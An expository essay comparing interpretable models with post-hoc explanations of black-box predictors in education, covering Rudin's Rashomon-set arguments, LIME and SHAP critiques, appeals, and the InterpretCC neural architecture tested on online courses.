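This is strong evidence that a court can buy a complex model and get no extra accuracy. It is weaker evidence against black boxes with post-hoc explanations, because COMPAS is not a machine-learning model. Experts designed it, and Rudin says its documentation indicates that it would be interpretable if the owner published it. Secrecy, rather than complexity, makes it a black box. The closest parallel in education is a college that buys a vendor's undisclosed risk score when it could fit a short formula to its own records. The comparison has little bearing on a university that publishes its neural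 network and adds SHAP values.

### The Rashomon-set argument

Why should accurate and readable models exist in so many fields? Rudin doesn't claim that the world is simple. She argues that a finite dataset usually can't single out one best model, and that some of the many good ones are likely to be simple. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Many different models predict about equally well on the dataset, so the Rashomon set is large.
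2. Every good complicated model has a simple model close to it, which gives similar predictions.
3. Models with similar predictions have similar errors.
4. Therefore, if the Rashomon set is large enough, it also contains simple models.

For example, suppose a random forest's error rate is 1 percentage point higher than the best known model's, and a small tree makes the same prediction as the forest for 97% of students. The error rates of the tree and the forest can't differ by more than 3 points, so the tree's is at most 4 points higher than the best known model's. If the school counts any model within 4 points as good, the tree belongs to the Rashomon set. But 4 points may be too many, because in a college with 46,000 students it means up to 1,840 more wrong predictions.

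Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019) made the argument precise in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*. They assumed that every model in the Rashomon set has a simple model within distance δ, and that small changes in a model cause only small changes in its error. Under these assumptions, they proved that the set contains at least as many simple models as the number of non-overlapping balls of radius δ that fit inside it. A larger set has room for more balls, so the guaranteed minimum number of simple models is higher.

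They also give an artificial example in which the simple models are a random sample from 100,000 candidates. If 1% of the candidates are good, a sample of 526 is enough to guarantee, with at least 99% probability, that the best simple model has near-optimal accuracy. If only 0.1% are good, the sample must be 5,156. Nobody chooses simple models at random, but the example shows how strongly the guarantee depends on the size of the Rashomon set.

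The size of the Rashomon set has to be determined empirically, and it can differ from one school's data to the next. For many families of models, it can be proved mathematically that simple models lie close to complicated ones. Trees, for instance, can approximate almost any function. But a tree that closely follows a forest may need hundreds of leaves, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that a counsellor could read it. Semenova and her colleagues acknowledge that most of their conditions are hard to verify in practice, so they suggest running several standard algorithms as an indirect test. If all of them perform about equally well, the Rashomon set is probably large and a search for a simple model is worth the effort.

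Rudin, Zhong and colleagues (2024) ran that test in *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models*, using loan data with 23 features. FICO, the credit-scoring company, had released the data for a competition on explaining black-box models.

| Model | Accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 69.7% | 0.757 |
| Eight-layer neural network | 72.2% | 0.792 |
| Boosted trees | 72.3% | 0.789 |
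| Logistic regression | 73.1% | 0.801 |
| Two-layer additive risk model (interpretable) | 73.8% | 0.806 |

Accuracy varied by about 2 percentage points between test samples, so most of these models are effectively tied. A single decision tree with seven leaves also reached about 72% accuracy.

However, the tied models relied on different features. Scrambling an outside risk estimate raised the boosted trees' error measure by 18%, but the additive model's by only 1%. Something similar seems to happen with student data. *Towards responsible AI for education* (Hooshyar, Šír and colleagues, 2025) describes a comparison of models that predicted Estonian pupils' results in a national mathematics exam. Even methods of the same general type differed on which features mattered most.

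A counsellor can learn from an interpretable model why it flagged Lena, but an equally accurate model might have flagged her for another reason, or not at all. This is awkward for Rudin as well as for her opponents. Rudin sees the choice of models as an advantage, because experts can pick the one that makes most sense to them, but it also means that Lena's score depends partly on which model the school happened to pick.

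### Why noisy outcomes favour simple models

Semenova, Chen and colleagues later suggested, in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (2023), that Rashomon sets are so often large because outcomes are partly random. Two students with identical records can end up differently because one gets a new job or falls ill. No model, however complicated, can predict this from the records.

Their explanation starts with noise, which makes models harder to compare. Suppose a model misclassifies 10% of students. If random noise reversed a fifth of the outcomes, it would misclassify 26%. With 1,000 test students, the typical sampling error in that figure would rise from about 0.9 to 1.4 percentage points. A flexible model can then fit random patterns in its training data and do badly on new students. An analyst who tests the model on students left out of training will notice this and switch to a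 simpler kind of model. When the team added noise to four datasets, the best depth for a decision tree fell.

The number of candidate models matters too. Rudin and Carlson (2019), in *The Secrets of Machine Learning*, give a standard bound:

true error ≤ training error + √[(ln |F| + ln(1/δ)) / 2n]

Here |F| is the number of candidate models, n is the number of students, and the bound holds with probability 1 − δ. For 1,000 students, 20 yes-or-no features and a probability of 95%, the second term is about 9 percentage points for trees two questions deep and 17 points for trees four questions deep. The real gap is usually much smaller because the bound covers the worst case, but the bound shows why the training results of a simple model deserve more trust.

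The last step is that a larger fraction of the models in a simple family are good. Semenova and colleagues proved this for decision trees under certain assumptions and observed it for trees or linear models on 19 datasets. In another experiment, they reversed up to 25% of the outcomes in 12 datasets, and the number of good trees rose on average. They acknowledge that the evidence linking noise to large Rashomon sets comes mostly from experiments rather than tight mathematical bounds. They list education among the fields where a large share of models is often good.

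Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, limits the claim to noisy outcomes. Image recognition has little noise, since a photograph that contains a chair always contains a chair, and very complicated neural networks have a real advantage there. In 2001, the statistician Leo Breiman believed that accurate models generally had to be complex. Rudin thinks this was because he compared black boxes with linear models and CART trees. She counts additive models and optimised trees as simple too, as long as they fit on an index card or a sheet of paper.

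This version is easier to defend than the claim in the paper with Carlson that people can "pretty much always" find an accurate interpretable model. It seems to fit dropout well, since much of what makes a student leave happens after the prediction. It may fit less well when the model predicts something more immediate, such as whether a student will answer the next question correctly.

Noise also explains why simple models could predict student performance well but explain black boxes poorly. A black box always gives the same record the same score, so its predictions contain no noise. Rudin and colleagues note that imitating a fixed model therefore generally involves a trade-off between simplicity and fidelity, even where there is none between simplicity and accuracy. Two models that each predict correctly for 80% of students can disagree on up to 40% of them, so a small decision tree might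 predict dropout as well as a random forest does but still describe the forest poorly.

### Secrecy, gaming and hidden patterns

Rudin considers trade secrecy the biggest obstacle to interpretable models. A company that charges for predictions could lose its income if customers could see that its model had only three rules. She sees policy as the only way around this. She also objects that the company profits from the model while other people are harmed by its mistakes. For example, a vendor loses nothing if a wrong score steers a student away from nursing.

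Some defenders of secrecy argue that people will game a model they can read. Rudin replies that a system open to gaming was probably badly designed. If a credit score measures creditworthiness well, people who improve their score become better borrowers. Her argument holds for attendance and finished assignments, because a student who improves them has done what the school wanted. But a student can log in every day without studying, so the argument fails for logins, which may be a useful predictor only as long as students don't know they count. The school could drop logins from the model, but the model might then be less accurate.

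Rudin argues that an interpretable model, if it is flexible enough, can find the same hidden patterns that others credit to black boxes. For example, the four-leaf tree for Lena's school captures the interaction between her two problems. The argument is weaker for patterns that involve many features at once, because neither a small tree nor a readable additive model can represent them.

Rudin objects that nobody knows in advance which counterfactual is easiest for a given person, and notes that the difficulty can change over time. A student who plans to raise her attendance may find after two weeks that her employer won't move her shifts, so attending more is no longer the easiest change for her to make.

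She concedes that interpretable models can take significant effort to build. Someone has to build suitable features and decide what "interpretable" means for the model's users, and the search for the best model is often computationally hard. One of her medical collaborators spent months trying to build a scoring system by hand. Many organisations have no analysts with the right training. She answers that analysts' time costs less than a flawed model in a high-stakes decision. This argument is persuasive for a state that scores every pupil, but less so for a small college with one analyst and a system used only to offer tutoring.

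### Two policy proposals

The stronger of two possible rules that Rudin suggests would bar anyone from deploying a black box for certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs equally well. A company that sold a black box anyway could be guilty of a kind of false advertising. To keep developers interested, a buyer could pay them a lump sum for an interpretable model and release it to the public. Rudin acknowledges that the rule could discourage companies from doing useful work if governments applied it too broadly.

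The weaker rule would require organisations that introduce black boxes to report the accuracy of interpretable models. The public could then see how much accuracy the black box adds and judge whether the black box is worth using. The organisation would also have to try interpretable models, which it might otherwise never do.

The stronger rule would be difficult to enforce. Someone would have to decide what counts as the same performance, and one team's failure to find a good interpretable model doesn't prove that none exists. The reporting rule avoids both problems, and a college could adopt it now by asking vendors to fit an additive model and a small tree to the same records and report the results side by side. A vendor would have a reason to fit these models badly, since weak baselines would make its own model look better. Rudin expects the risk of criticism to discourage careless baselines,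 but critics would need access to the data, and student records are confidential.

By 2024 Rudin and colleagues were arguing that interpretable models should be the default for many high-stakes decisions, where outcomes are noisy and such models have already done well on similar problems. They allow exceptions when a model is 100% accurate, when nobody needs a reason for its output, and when an interpretable one is impractical to build. None of these exceptions obviously applies to dropout prediction. They recommend fitting black-box models first to see how much accuracy is possible, then trying to match it with interpretable algorithms from the 2020s.

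### Reception in education research

Education researchers were making a related case when Rudin first circulated her paper. Hooshyar and colleagues cite a 2018 paper by Conati and colleagues for the view that transparent, step-by-step reasoning gives people more control over educational software and makes it easier to troubleshoot. They also cite it for the view that interpretability helps build trust and uncover bias.

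Hooshyar and colleagues accept almost all of Rudin's criticism of post-hoc explanation. They list unreliable explanations of black boxes among nine unresolved problems with AI in education, and they warn that LIME and SHAP can give teachers false confidence. But they disagree with her about accuracy, arguing that decision trees and linear regression often underperform because their structure is too simple to capture complicated relationships. One of the three works they cite for this dates from 2007, before the current tree-optimising algorithms existed, so it isn't evidence against Rudin's claim about modern methods.

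Hooshyar and colleagues' more serious objection is that many studies still use models that ignore the order of events. A student whose quiz scores fall from 80 to 50 over a term can have the same average as one whose scores rise from 50 to 80, and a model given only the average can't tell them apart. An analyst could add the change in score as a feature for an additive model to use, but would have to think of it first, whereas a neural network designed for sequences can find such trends by itself.

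Hooshyar and colleagues favour neural-symbolic AI, which builds expert knowledge, such as rules about how students learn, into a neural network. Like Rudin, they want a model's reasoning to be readable from the start, but they don't think the model has to be small enough to fit on a sheet of paper.

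## The case for explaining black boxes

Anyone who wants a school to use a black box and explain its predictions afterwards has to show both that a black box is a reasonable choice and that the explanations are good enough to act on. Most well-known arguments support only one of these claims. For example, a good track record is a reason to use a model whether or not anyone explains its predictions.

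How good an explanation has to be depends on who reads it. A counsellor with ten minutes before she meets Lena needs a sensible place to start the conversation. A student appealing against a placement in remedial maths needs the actual reasons for it, because she has to show that one of them was mistaken.

Liao and Varshney (2022) point out in *Human-Centered Explainable AI (XAI)* that developers often choose black boxes because they predict better on the data at hand, take less work or come ready-made. In *Unpacking the Black Box*, for example, Nawae, Chankua and Longsaman (2026) used AutoGluon, a program that builds, tunes and combines many models automatically, to predict from the records of 4,424 students at a Portuguese polytechnic whether each would graduate, drop out or still be enrolled. They then trained a decision tree to imitate the model as a whole and used LIME to explain individual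 predictions. Academic results mattered most, but unpaid tuition fees also had a significant influence, and LIME linked dropout to a difficult first year and to the student's age at enrolment.

Rudin conceded that interpretable models can take a lot of effort to build, a problem that automation partly solves. But the explanations also need checking, because LIME's results can be unstable, as Nawae and colleagues note.

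### Reliability without explanation

Some philosophers think that a model with a proven record may not need an explanation at all. London (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*, is one of several who would emphasize reliability over the common view that an expert should also be able to justify a recommendation from causal knowledge of the field. Medicine has plenty of precedents, such as aspirin, which doctors prescribed for about seventy years before anyone knew how it relieves pain.

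In *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) argue for black boxes and, if anything, against explaining them. They reject post-hoc explanation as a way to earn users' trust, citing a review of 34 explanation systems, most of which gave users only shallow explanations. They would prefer that experts test a model's predictions against real outcomes or that developers build interpretable models, and would keep explanation tools for jobs such as debugging.

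A model's track record is often enough for a counsellor to act on. If 70 of the last 100 students with risk scores like Lena's dropped out, the counsellor should call Lena. The counsellor won't know from the record what to ask about, but can find out by talking to her.

Knowing how often a model is right is much less useful in an appeal. Suppose a model sends 200 students to remedial maths and is right about 170 of them, or 85%. The other 30 belong in the regular class. If a student says she is one of the 30, the college can't answer her by citing the 85%, because that figure would be the same whether or not she was right.

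Reliability is also harder to demonstrate in a school than in a drug trial, because helping flagged students changes the outcomes the model predicted. It is even harder to demonstrate for placement, since a student in the remedial class doesn't take the regular one and nobody sees whether she would have passed it. A college could test this by ignoring the model for a random sample of students, but few would be comfortable with that.

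Even a well-tested model can fail in a new setting. In *The Allure of Simplicity*, Grote gives this as one of two reasons why opacity matters in medicine. The other is that opacity can make it harder for doctors and machines to make good decisions together. Ribeiro and his co-authors described a classifier that reliably told wolves from huskies in its own set of photographs, but did so by detecting snow. LIME revealed the problem, which an accuracy test on similar photographs would have missed. A dropout model could similarly depend on how one campus records attendance. Explanations can therefore help an analyst judge whether a model's good performance is likely to continue, though this takes time.

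Defenders of accuracy in medicine have called the preference for interpretable systems a "lethal prejudice", because more patients may die if a system is less accurate. Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022), in *The virtues of interpretable medical AI*, reply that clinicians may prefer an interpretable system to a more accurate black box, and that this alone gives designers a reason to build the interpretable system. An accurate system does no good if doctors ignore it. School counsellors could also ignore an accurate black box, but how much accuracy a school would give up by using an interpretable model has to be measured.

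*On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, a recent review of both sides of the medical debate, finds the case against autonomous black boxes compelling but doesn't extend it to every medical AI that lacks explanations. The same distinction seems sensible for schools. A counsellor who gets an unexplained flag about a student can still use her judgement, but if a system assigns students to remedial classes by itself, nobody is there to notice when it is wrong.

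### The double-standard argument

Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019) argue in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* that people hold algorithms to a standard that human decision-makers don't meet. People can give reasons for their decisions, but those reasons often don't describe how they decided. In one experiment, Petter Johansson and colleagues asked participants to pick the more attractive of two faces, then secretly handed them the other picture. Most didn't notice, and they sincerely explained why they had chosen the face they had rejected.

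Zerilli and his co-authors object to a 2018 report in which a UK House of Lords committee said that no AI system with a substantial effect on someone's life should be used unless it can generate a full explanation of its decisions. Judges, by comparison, are not asked to describe how their brains work. Young (2022), writing for the British Psychological Society, reports a related suggestion by Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues that people demand more of algorithms because they wrongly believe they understand how humans decide.

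Zerilli's team supports a right to an explanation, but thinks it should be the kind people give each other, which covers the main factors behind a decision and not the internal process that produced it. A counsellor might say she recommended tutoring for Lena because of Lena's absences and the course Lena failed. A short list of features from LIME or SHAP looks much like this, and the counsellor can read it in a minute.

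However, the comparison between black boxes and humans ignores the option of using an interpretable model. If a school can fit a small tree or an additive model with about the same accuracy, the opacity of human counsellors is no reason to choose a black box. Zerilli and his colleagues accept that important decisions should be as transparent as they can reasonably be made. In *Algorithmic and human decision making*, Günther and Kasirzadeh argue that this concession weakens their case, because if people can make an algorithm more transparent than a brain, they have a reason to do so.

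Günther and Kasirzadeh also argue that everyday reasons are sometimes not enough. In the Lion Air crash that killed 189 people, a control system on a Boeing 737 Max pushed the plane's nose down because a faulty sensor indicated that the nose was too high. To prevent another crash, engineers had to know that the system depended on a single sensor, not just that it "believed" the plane was climbing. Similarly, suppose a school's software marks everyone on a field trip absent, and a model flags them as a result. "Too many absences" would accurately explain the flags, but to correct them, staff would need to know where the model gets its attendance data.

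Another argument is that some networks combine inputs into quantities with no everyday meaning, so nobody can accurately explain their predictions in ordinary words. This is a bigger problem for networks that process images than for those that use student records, though a network trained on thousands of clicks in learning software could have it too.

Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, grants that machines can be as transparent as people, but he worries about the part that stays hidden. Human thinking is opaque in ways that are stable and much the same from person to person, so its failures are familiar. Opaque AI systems differ from one another and change quickly, and they may discriminate in ways nobody has seen before. Hill's most dramatic example, an AI that turns the universe into paper clips, does not apply to a model that can only output a risk score, but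 his point about discrimination does. A school knows roughly what a prejudiced counsellor might do, and her prejudice affects her own caseload, while an odd pattern in a state's model affects every pupil in the state.

People also partly commit themselves to the reasons they give, which matters most in an appeal. In follow-up experiments, participants who had defended the wrong face later chose that face again. So a counsellor's stated reason may help predict her next decision even if it poorly describes how she made the last one. If she tells one student that a failed algebra test put her in the remedial class, and then lets another student with the same record skip it, the first student has grounds for complaint. SHAP values don't constrain the model's later predictions in this way. The school could commit itself by publishing a rule that it applies to everyone, but then it would be using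 an interpretable model.

### Explanations as idealised models

The most developed reply to Rudin's charge that post-hoc explanations must be wrong comes from the philosophy of science. In *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, Fleisher (2022) accepts the facts behind the charge, that LIME's linear model computes something different from the black box and that their predictions sometimes differ. He denies that this means the explanation gives little understanding.

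Scientists often learn from models that they know to be false. The ideal gas law assumes that gas molecules never interact. They do, but at low pressure and high temperature this hardly affects how pressure, volume and temperature are related. The false assumption makes the law simple and shows physicists what they can safely ignore. Fleisher thinks LIME works in the same way. It reduces a complicated model to a few weights and sets the rest to zero, which indicates that the features with zero weight made little difference. It also focuses on small changes to a person's record, which are usually the ones a person can make.

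Advait Sarkar, a researcher at Microsoft, goes further and argues that a model can be useful even when both it and its explanation are wrong.

Liao and Varshney defend approximation on more practical grounds, as a kind of translation between a model and a person who can't follow it. A rough rule may be enough for someone who only wants to predict what a system will do, but someone diagnosing a particular fault may need the whole causal chain. They add that developers have a duty to tell people about the limits of approximate explanations, but still lack a well-founded method for doing so.

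The comparison with physics is weakest on that last problem. People who use the gas law generally know when it fails. Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, accepts that a false explanation can be a good one, but points out that the audience for explanations of AI often knows little about machine learning and can't tell where the simplifications are. A counsellor who sees "absences +23, failed course +33" can't know which features LIME dropped.

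Sullivan also describes a simplification that went wrong. To save computing time, the modellers behind a Dutch government model of nitrogen pollution assumed that nitrogen from roads spread only 5 kilometres, while letting nitrogen from farms travel much further. This put too much of the blame on farms, and the modellers later removed the assumption. An explanation of a dropout flag could mislead in the same way if it included a student's grades but left out her unpaid college bill, making a money problem look like a problem with her studying.

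She therefore wants to know whether an explanation distorts only things that didn't affect the decision. One test is to remove the features that the explanation leaves out and see whether the black box makes the same decision. Suppose Lena's school adds tuition payments to its model, Lena has an unpaid bill, and LIME explains her 70% risk by her absences and her failed course alone. An analyst can change the bill to "paid" and run the model again. If the risk falls to 65%, Lena is still above the 50% threshold, so leaving out the bill did no harm. If it falls to 45%, Lena would not have been flagged without the unpaid bill, and the counsellor has prepared to discuss only her absences and her failed course.

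The full test covers every combination of the omitted features. If a model has 26 features and an explanation lists five, the other 21 can be combined in about 2 million ways. Analysts could test a sample, but Sullivan knew of no experiment that had run such a test on LIME or SHAP. She concluded from indirect evidence that both probably distort more than they should. In one comparison, for example, the best explanation method agreed with the black box only about 85% of the time. Fleisher concedes that explanation methods often disagree with each other and that successful uses may still be rare. He argues that a good post-hoc explanation is possible, but does not go so far as to recommend the current methods.

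The defence mostly holds for the counsellor with ten minutes. If LIME names the wrong feature, Lena can say she comes to class but can't pay her bill, and the mistake has wasted only a few minutes. Sullivan suggests that using several explanation methods together might give a better picture than any one of them, but doubts that this would help anyone except engineers, because conflicting explanations can confuse people.

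The defence fails by Fleisher's own standard when a student appeals. He distinguishes understanding how a system behaves from giving someone the reasons for how she was treated, and says that those reasons have to be true. If a bank tells an applicant that it refused her loan because of her income, but the real reason was something else, it has not respected her right to an explanation. A college that gives a student a LIME explanation as the grounds for her placement also risks giving her a false reason, because these explanations are usually, but not always, close to the truth.

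The analogy with science is not a reason to choose a black box. Physicists use simplified descriptions of gases because they can't replace the gases with simpler ones, but a school can often replace its model with a simpler one.

### Counterfactuals and appeals

In 2018 Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell proposed giving people counterfactual explanations without opening the black box. According to Sullivan, they meant these explanations to help people understand a decision, contest it, and learn what to change to get a different one. The approach has an obvious appeal for vendors, who can tell a student that better attendance would have cleared her flag while keeping the model secret.

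Running the model on a changed record is especially useful for contesting mistakes in the data. If the college recorded 12 absences and the student can prove there were only 4, staff can enter the correct number and see whether the placement changes. This gives them an exact answer without anyone having to understand the model. Muralidharan and Savulescu argue more generally that openness about an algorithm's inner workings isn't the best way to promote fairness or help people contest decisions.

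Telling students what they could change works less well when their complaint is about the model itself. Suppose a college sends everyone with a 50% or higher predicted risk of failing regular maths to the remedial class. A 34-year-old student has a predicted risk of 55%, of which her age accounts for 20 percentage points and her absences for 6. Because she can't change her age, the explanation she receives is that better attendance would have lowered her risk to 49% and put her in the regular class. This is true, but it leaves out her age, which did most to put her in the remedial class and which she would have the best grounds to object to. Age is a realistic example, as it was among the features that LIME linked to dropout in the Portuguese data.

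Sullivan attributes the problem to using one explanation both to explain a decision and to give advice. Explaining a decision means finding what made the biggest difference in the model. Useful advice has to be about something the person can change, and it has to work in the world as well as in the model. If Lena gives up her night job to come to class, she may fall behind on her tuition payments, which also affect the model's prediction. To foresee this, the software would need at least a rough model of how the features cause one another, which most methods that generate such advice don't try to build.

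Sullivan thinks advice can legitimately leave out the main reason for a decision, as long as nobody presents it as an explanation. A counsellor could give advice on those terms. In ten minutes, she can tell Lena, "Coming to class more often would lower your score," and Lena can tell her whether that is realistic. A student who wants to contest the model needs the list of features and how much each one counted.

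Counterfactuals also give little reason to choose a black box over a readable model. Staff can follow the branches of a small decision tree to find every change that would have led to a different result, including changes that a vendor might not disclose.

### How vague "interpretable" is

Another way to defend explaining black boxes is to question whether the alternative, an interpretable model, is clearly defined. Fleisher notes that researchers often treat interpretability as something they know when they see it. KDnuggets' *The Myth of Model Interpretability* (2015) challenges the assumption that a large linear model is necessarily easier to interpret than a neural network. Researchers also differ on what the word "interpretable" describes, since Rudin applies it to models and Zerilli (2022) only to explanations. Speith and colleagues see the lack of clarity about what it means to understand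 an AI system as an obstacle to the whole field, because lawyers, ethicists and computer scientists have to work together in it.

If a college insisted on an "interpretable" system, a vendor could offer a logistic regression with 200 features. A counsellor with ten minutes to read it would have three seconds for each feature. A list of the five features that mattered most would help her more, and LIME and SHAP provide roughly that.

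Still, a summary of the long formula would be more informative than a summary of a black box. Each contribution in a plain logistic regression shows how much the log-odds would fall if that feature returned to its reference value, whatever the student's other features were. Lena's SHAP values didn't show this, because her two problems interacted. The student with an appeal benefits even more from the formula, because she isn't limited to ten minutes. She or someone helping her could spend a weekend checking all 200 features against her records.

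Fleisher addresses the vagueness by defining interpretability relative to a person. A model is interpretable to someone if she can understand it well enough for her purpose, and understanding includes being able to use the information. A school could test this by giving counsellors a model for ten minutes and then asking how a student's score would change if she stopped missing class. Counsellors would probably pass with a seven-leaf tree and fail with the 200-feature formula. The same test would work for explanations, which need it just as much. Afroogh and colleagues complain that researchers use "explanation" for everything from rigorous science to any story that helps people make sense of a prediction.

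The objection counts against a rule that approves models by type, such as "linear models only", but it doesn't justify a school buying a black box or show that post-hoc explanations work.

### When the school can't see inside

Many schools have little choice of model. A college may be under contract with a vendor or have nobody who could build a replacement. Liao and Varshney note that anyone who uses an off-the-shelf opaque system has to rely on post-hoc methods to explain it. This is probably the best practical argument for such methods, because it holds even if using black boxes is a bad idea.

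A college can learn more about a vendor's model if the vendor lets it submit invented records. An analyst could then take 500 real records, change only the postcode and count how many flags change. If 40 change, the postcode matters, and the college has learned this without trusting a simplified model. If none change, the postcode probably matters little by itself, though other features may carry the same information.

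If the vendor scores only enrolled students, the analyst can't change one feature at a time to see how the score changes. She can fit a simple model to the scores, as ProPublica did with COMPAS, but then she can't easily tell a feature the vendor's model uses from one that is only correlated with a feature it uses. A dishonest vendor could also hide which features matter. Sullivan cites work by Slack and colleagues, who hid a model's most important feature from both LIME and SHAP.

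A college can also audit a system without explaining its predictions. If it has the scores and knows who later dropped out, it can calculate precision and recall for each group of students, even if the vendor keeps the model secret. This could show, for example, that the system misses more part-time students than full-time ones. It wouldn't show why, but altering a few student records and comparing the scores might.

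A counsellor with ten minutes can't do this work, so an analyst has to do it beforehand and tell her which features the system seems to rely on. Appeals are harder for the college, because it can only make an informed guess about why the vendor's system gave the score. It can correct the student's record and ask for a new score, or have a teacher decide the placement without one. When the contract comes up for renewal, the college can demand the right to submit test records, or it can stop buying the system.

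## The case for neural networks built to be interpretable

Some researchers think schools shouldn't have to choose between a small model and a black box with explanations added. Swamy, Frej and Käser (2023), in *The future of human-centric eXplainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) is not post-hoc explanations*, call for neural networks whose structure lets people see how they reach a prediction. They agree with Rudin that post-hoc explanations can be unfaithful to the model. But they don't want to return to decision trees and logistic regression, and they expect developers to keep preferring deep networks, which they consider more capable and easier to use.

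That forecast about developers doesn't show that student records need a neural network. Hooshyar and colleagues gave a better reason, which is that networks designed for sequences can find trends an analyst hasn't thought of. An online course that records 45 features a week has 180 numbers for each student after four weeks, and nobody will want to inspect a curve for each one.

Swamy and her co-authors also disagree with Rudin less than it seems. They read her as recommending traditional models, but she has worked on an interpretable neural network for recognising images.

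### Five requirements for an explanation

The three authors list five requirements for explanations that people will use to make decisions:

- Real-time: the explanation is ready within seconds.
- Accurate: it reflects how the network reached its decision, or at least comes with a level of confidence. (This is fidelity, not accuracy in predicting outcomes.)
- Actionable: it helps someone decide what to do.
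- Human-interpretable: people outside computer science can understand it.
- Consistent: similar students get similar explanations, and a student's explanation doesn't change drastically from one prediction to the next.

In their view, post-hoc methods fall short on all five. The methods often take tens of minutes, seldom include a measure of confidence, and can give different results when run twice. How understandable and actionable the results are depends entirely on the model's inputs. Different explainers also produce conflicting explanations, as Swamy's team found in 2022 for online courses.

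Some of these complaints are too broad. LIME took under three seconds to explain a forest of 1,000 trees, and unhelpful inputs are a problem for every kind of model. The list also gives no reason to prefer neural networks to Rudin's models, since a seven-leaf tree provides instant and exact explanations.

### How InterpretCC works

InterpretCC, short for "interpretable conditional computation", is the main attempt to meet these requirements with student data. Swamy, Montariol and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsic User-Centric Interpretability through Global Mixture of Experts*, describe two versions. The simpler one, feature gating, works as follows:

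1. A network called the gate reads all of a student's features and gives each one a score.
2. The software turns each score into a number between 0 and 1 and keeps the features above a threshold, such as 0.7.
3. It blanks out the other features.
4. A second network predicts the outcome from the features that remain.
5. The list of remaining features is the explanation.

The gate can keep two features for one student and eight for another. A penalty during training discourages it from keeping many, much as λ discourages a tree from growing more leaves. Yes-or-no choices are hard to train because a slight change in a score usually doesn't change the choice. The software therefore adds random noise to the scores and treats each choice as a matter of degree when it adjusts the gate.

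In the other version, group routing, people first sort the features into meaningful groups, with each feature in only one group. Every group has its own small network, called an expert. The gate gives each group a weight, and after training only the experts whose groups have a weight above zero contribute to the prediction:

prediction = G₁(x) f₁(x₁) + G₂(x) f₂(x₂) + …

Here G₁(x) is the weight of group 1 for student x, x₁ is her data for the features in that group, and f₁ is that group's expert. Lena's school might have groups for attendance, coursework and payments. Suppose the gate gives them weights of 0.6, 0.4 and 0, and the attendance and coursework experts estimate her risk at 80% and 55%. Her predicted risk is then 0.6 × 80% + 0.4 × 55% = 70%. The counsellor would learn that attendance had the most weight, coursework had the rest, and no expert used her payments.

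The researchers tried three ways of grouping the features. One followed categories from learning science, such as effort, regularity and proactivity. Another grouped them by the papers they came from. For the third, the researchers asked GPT-4, a language model, to sort the features as an expert in learning would.

### Accuracy on four online courses

The team tested InterpretCC on four online courses with between 452 and 5,643 students. The models used data from the first 40% of each course to predict whether a student would pass. In one course, only about 10% of students passed, so a model that predicted failure for everyone would have been right about 90% of the time. The team therefore used balanced accuracy, which averages the share of passing students and the share of failing students that a model classifies correctly. By that measure, the same model would score 50%.

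Researchers compared InterpretCC with an ordinary neural network that processes weekly data in order, and with a neural additive model, which uses a separate small network to compute each feature's effect on the prediction.

| Course | Ordinary network | Neural additive model | Feature gating | Group routing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digital signal processing | 82.8% | 85.2% | 90.8% | 84.9% |
| Geomatics | 73.0% | 65.1% | 71.9% | 81.6% |
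| Household water treatment | 73.9% | 73.1% | 82.9% | 78.3% |
| African cities | 74.9% | 71.4% | 77.8% | 72.1% |

Feature gating was significantly better than the ordinary network on signal processing and water treatment, and group routing was significantly better on geomatics. The other differences between InterpretCC and the ordinary network were not statistically significant. These figures therefore show no sign that making the network interpretable reduced its accuracy.

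The gains are less certain. The team tested on a tenth of the geomatics course's 452 students, so group routing's lead of almost 9 points there amounts to about four students. The group-routing column also shows only the best of the three groupings for each course. With the same grouping for all four courses, the average would have ranged from about 1 point below the ordinary network's to about 2 points above it, depending on the grouping.

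An earlier version of *InterpretCC* (Swamy, Montariol and colleagues, 2024) includes a separate analysis of the signal-processing course, using 97 features, that is less favourable to feature gating. After 40% of the course, the ordinary network had an AUC of 0.86, while the versions with feature gating had AUCs between 0.78 and 0.82. After 60%, the figures were 0.98 and about 0.96. The gated versions did have higher balanced accuracy at the 40% point, at 71% to 77% compared with 65% for the ordinary network. This suggests that they set a better threshold between passing and failing but ranked the students less well. The ranking matters more to a school that sets its own threshold for flagging students.

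In the main experiments, feature gating gave short explanations, keeping about 10% of the 45 features, or four or five per student. For one student predicted to fail, it kept only the time between quiz attempts and the total time spent on problems. But in the 97-feature analysis, it kept between 21 and 38 features on average after 60% of the course, which is too many for a quick conversation. A short list can also leave out too much. On a breast-cancer dataset, feature gating was right for 78% of patients, compared with 90% for an ordinary network and 95% for group routing.

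The results on student data are evidence that a school doesn't need an ordinary black box. They don't show that it gains anything by choosing InterpretCC over the models Rudin recommends, because none of the comparisons included logistic regression, a small decision tree or an explainable boosting machine.

### What teachers thought of the explanations

Swamy and colleagues also recruited 56 teachers online to compare four kinds of explanation for predictions about four students in the signal-processing course. Two came from InterpretCC, one from the neural additive model, and one from a self-explaining neural network (SENN), which forms its own groups of features without human help. The teachers saw a short text and a graph for each prediction and rated the explanation from 1 to 5 on five criteria.

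| Criterion | Neural additive model | SENN | Group routing | Feature gating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Useful for understanding the prediction | 3.25 | 3.30 | 3.53 | 3.88 |
| Helps judge whether to trust the model | 3.28 | 3.64 | 3.36 | 3.78 |
| Helps give the student feedback | 3.08 | 3.25 | 3.37 | 3.77 |
| Has enough detail | 3.18 | 3.76 | 3.10 | 3.67 |
| Has no unnecessary detail | 3.13 | 2.82 | 3.72 | 3.68 |
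| Overall | 3.20 | 3.38 | 3.41 | 3.78 |

Teachers liked feature gating best overall and rated group routing about as highly as SENN. The researchers acknowledge that the presentation may have influenced these ratings. The additive model's graph showed 15 of its 180 effects, with names such as "Total Video Load Actions in week 0", while the feature-gating explanation could show two named features plotted over time.

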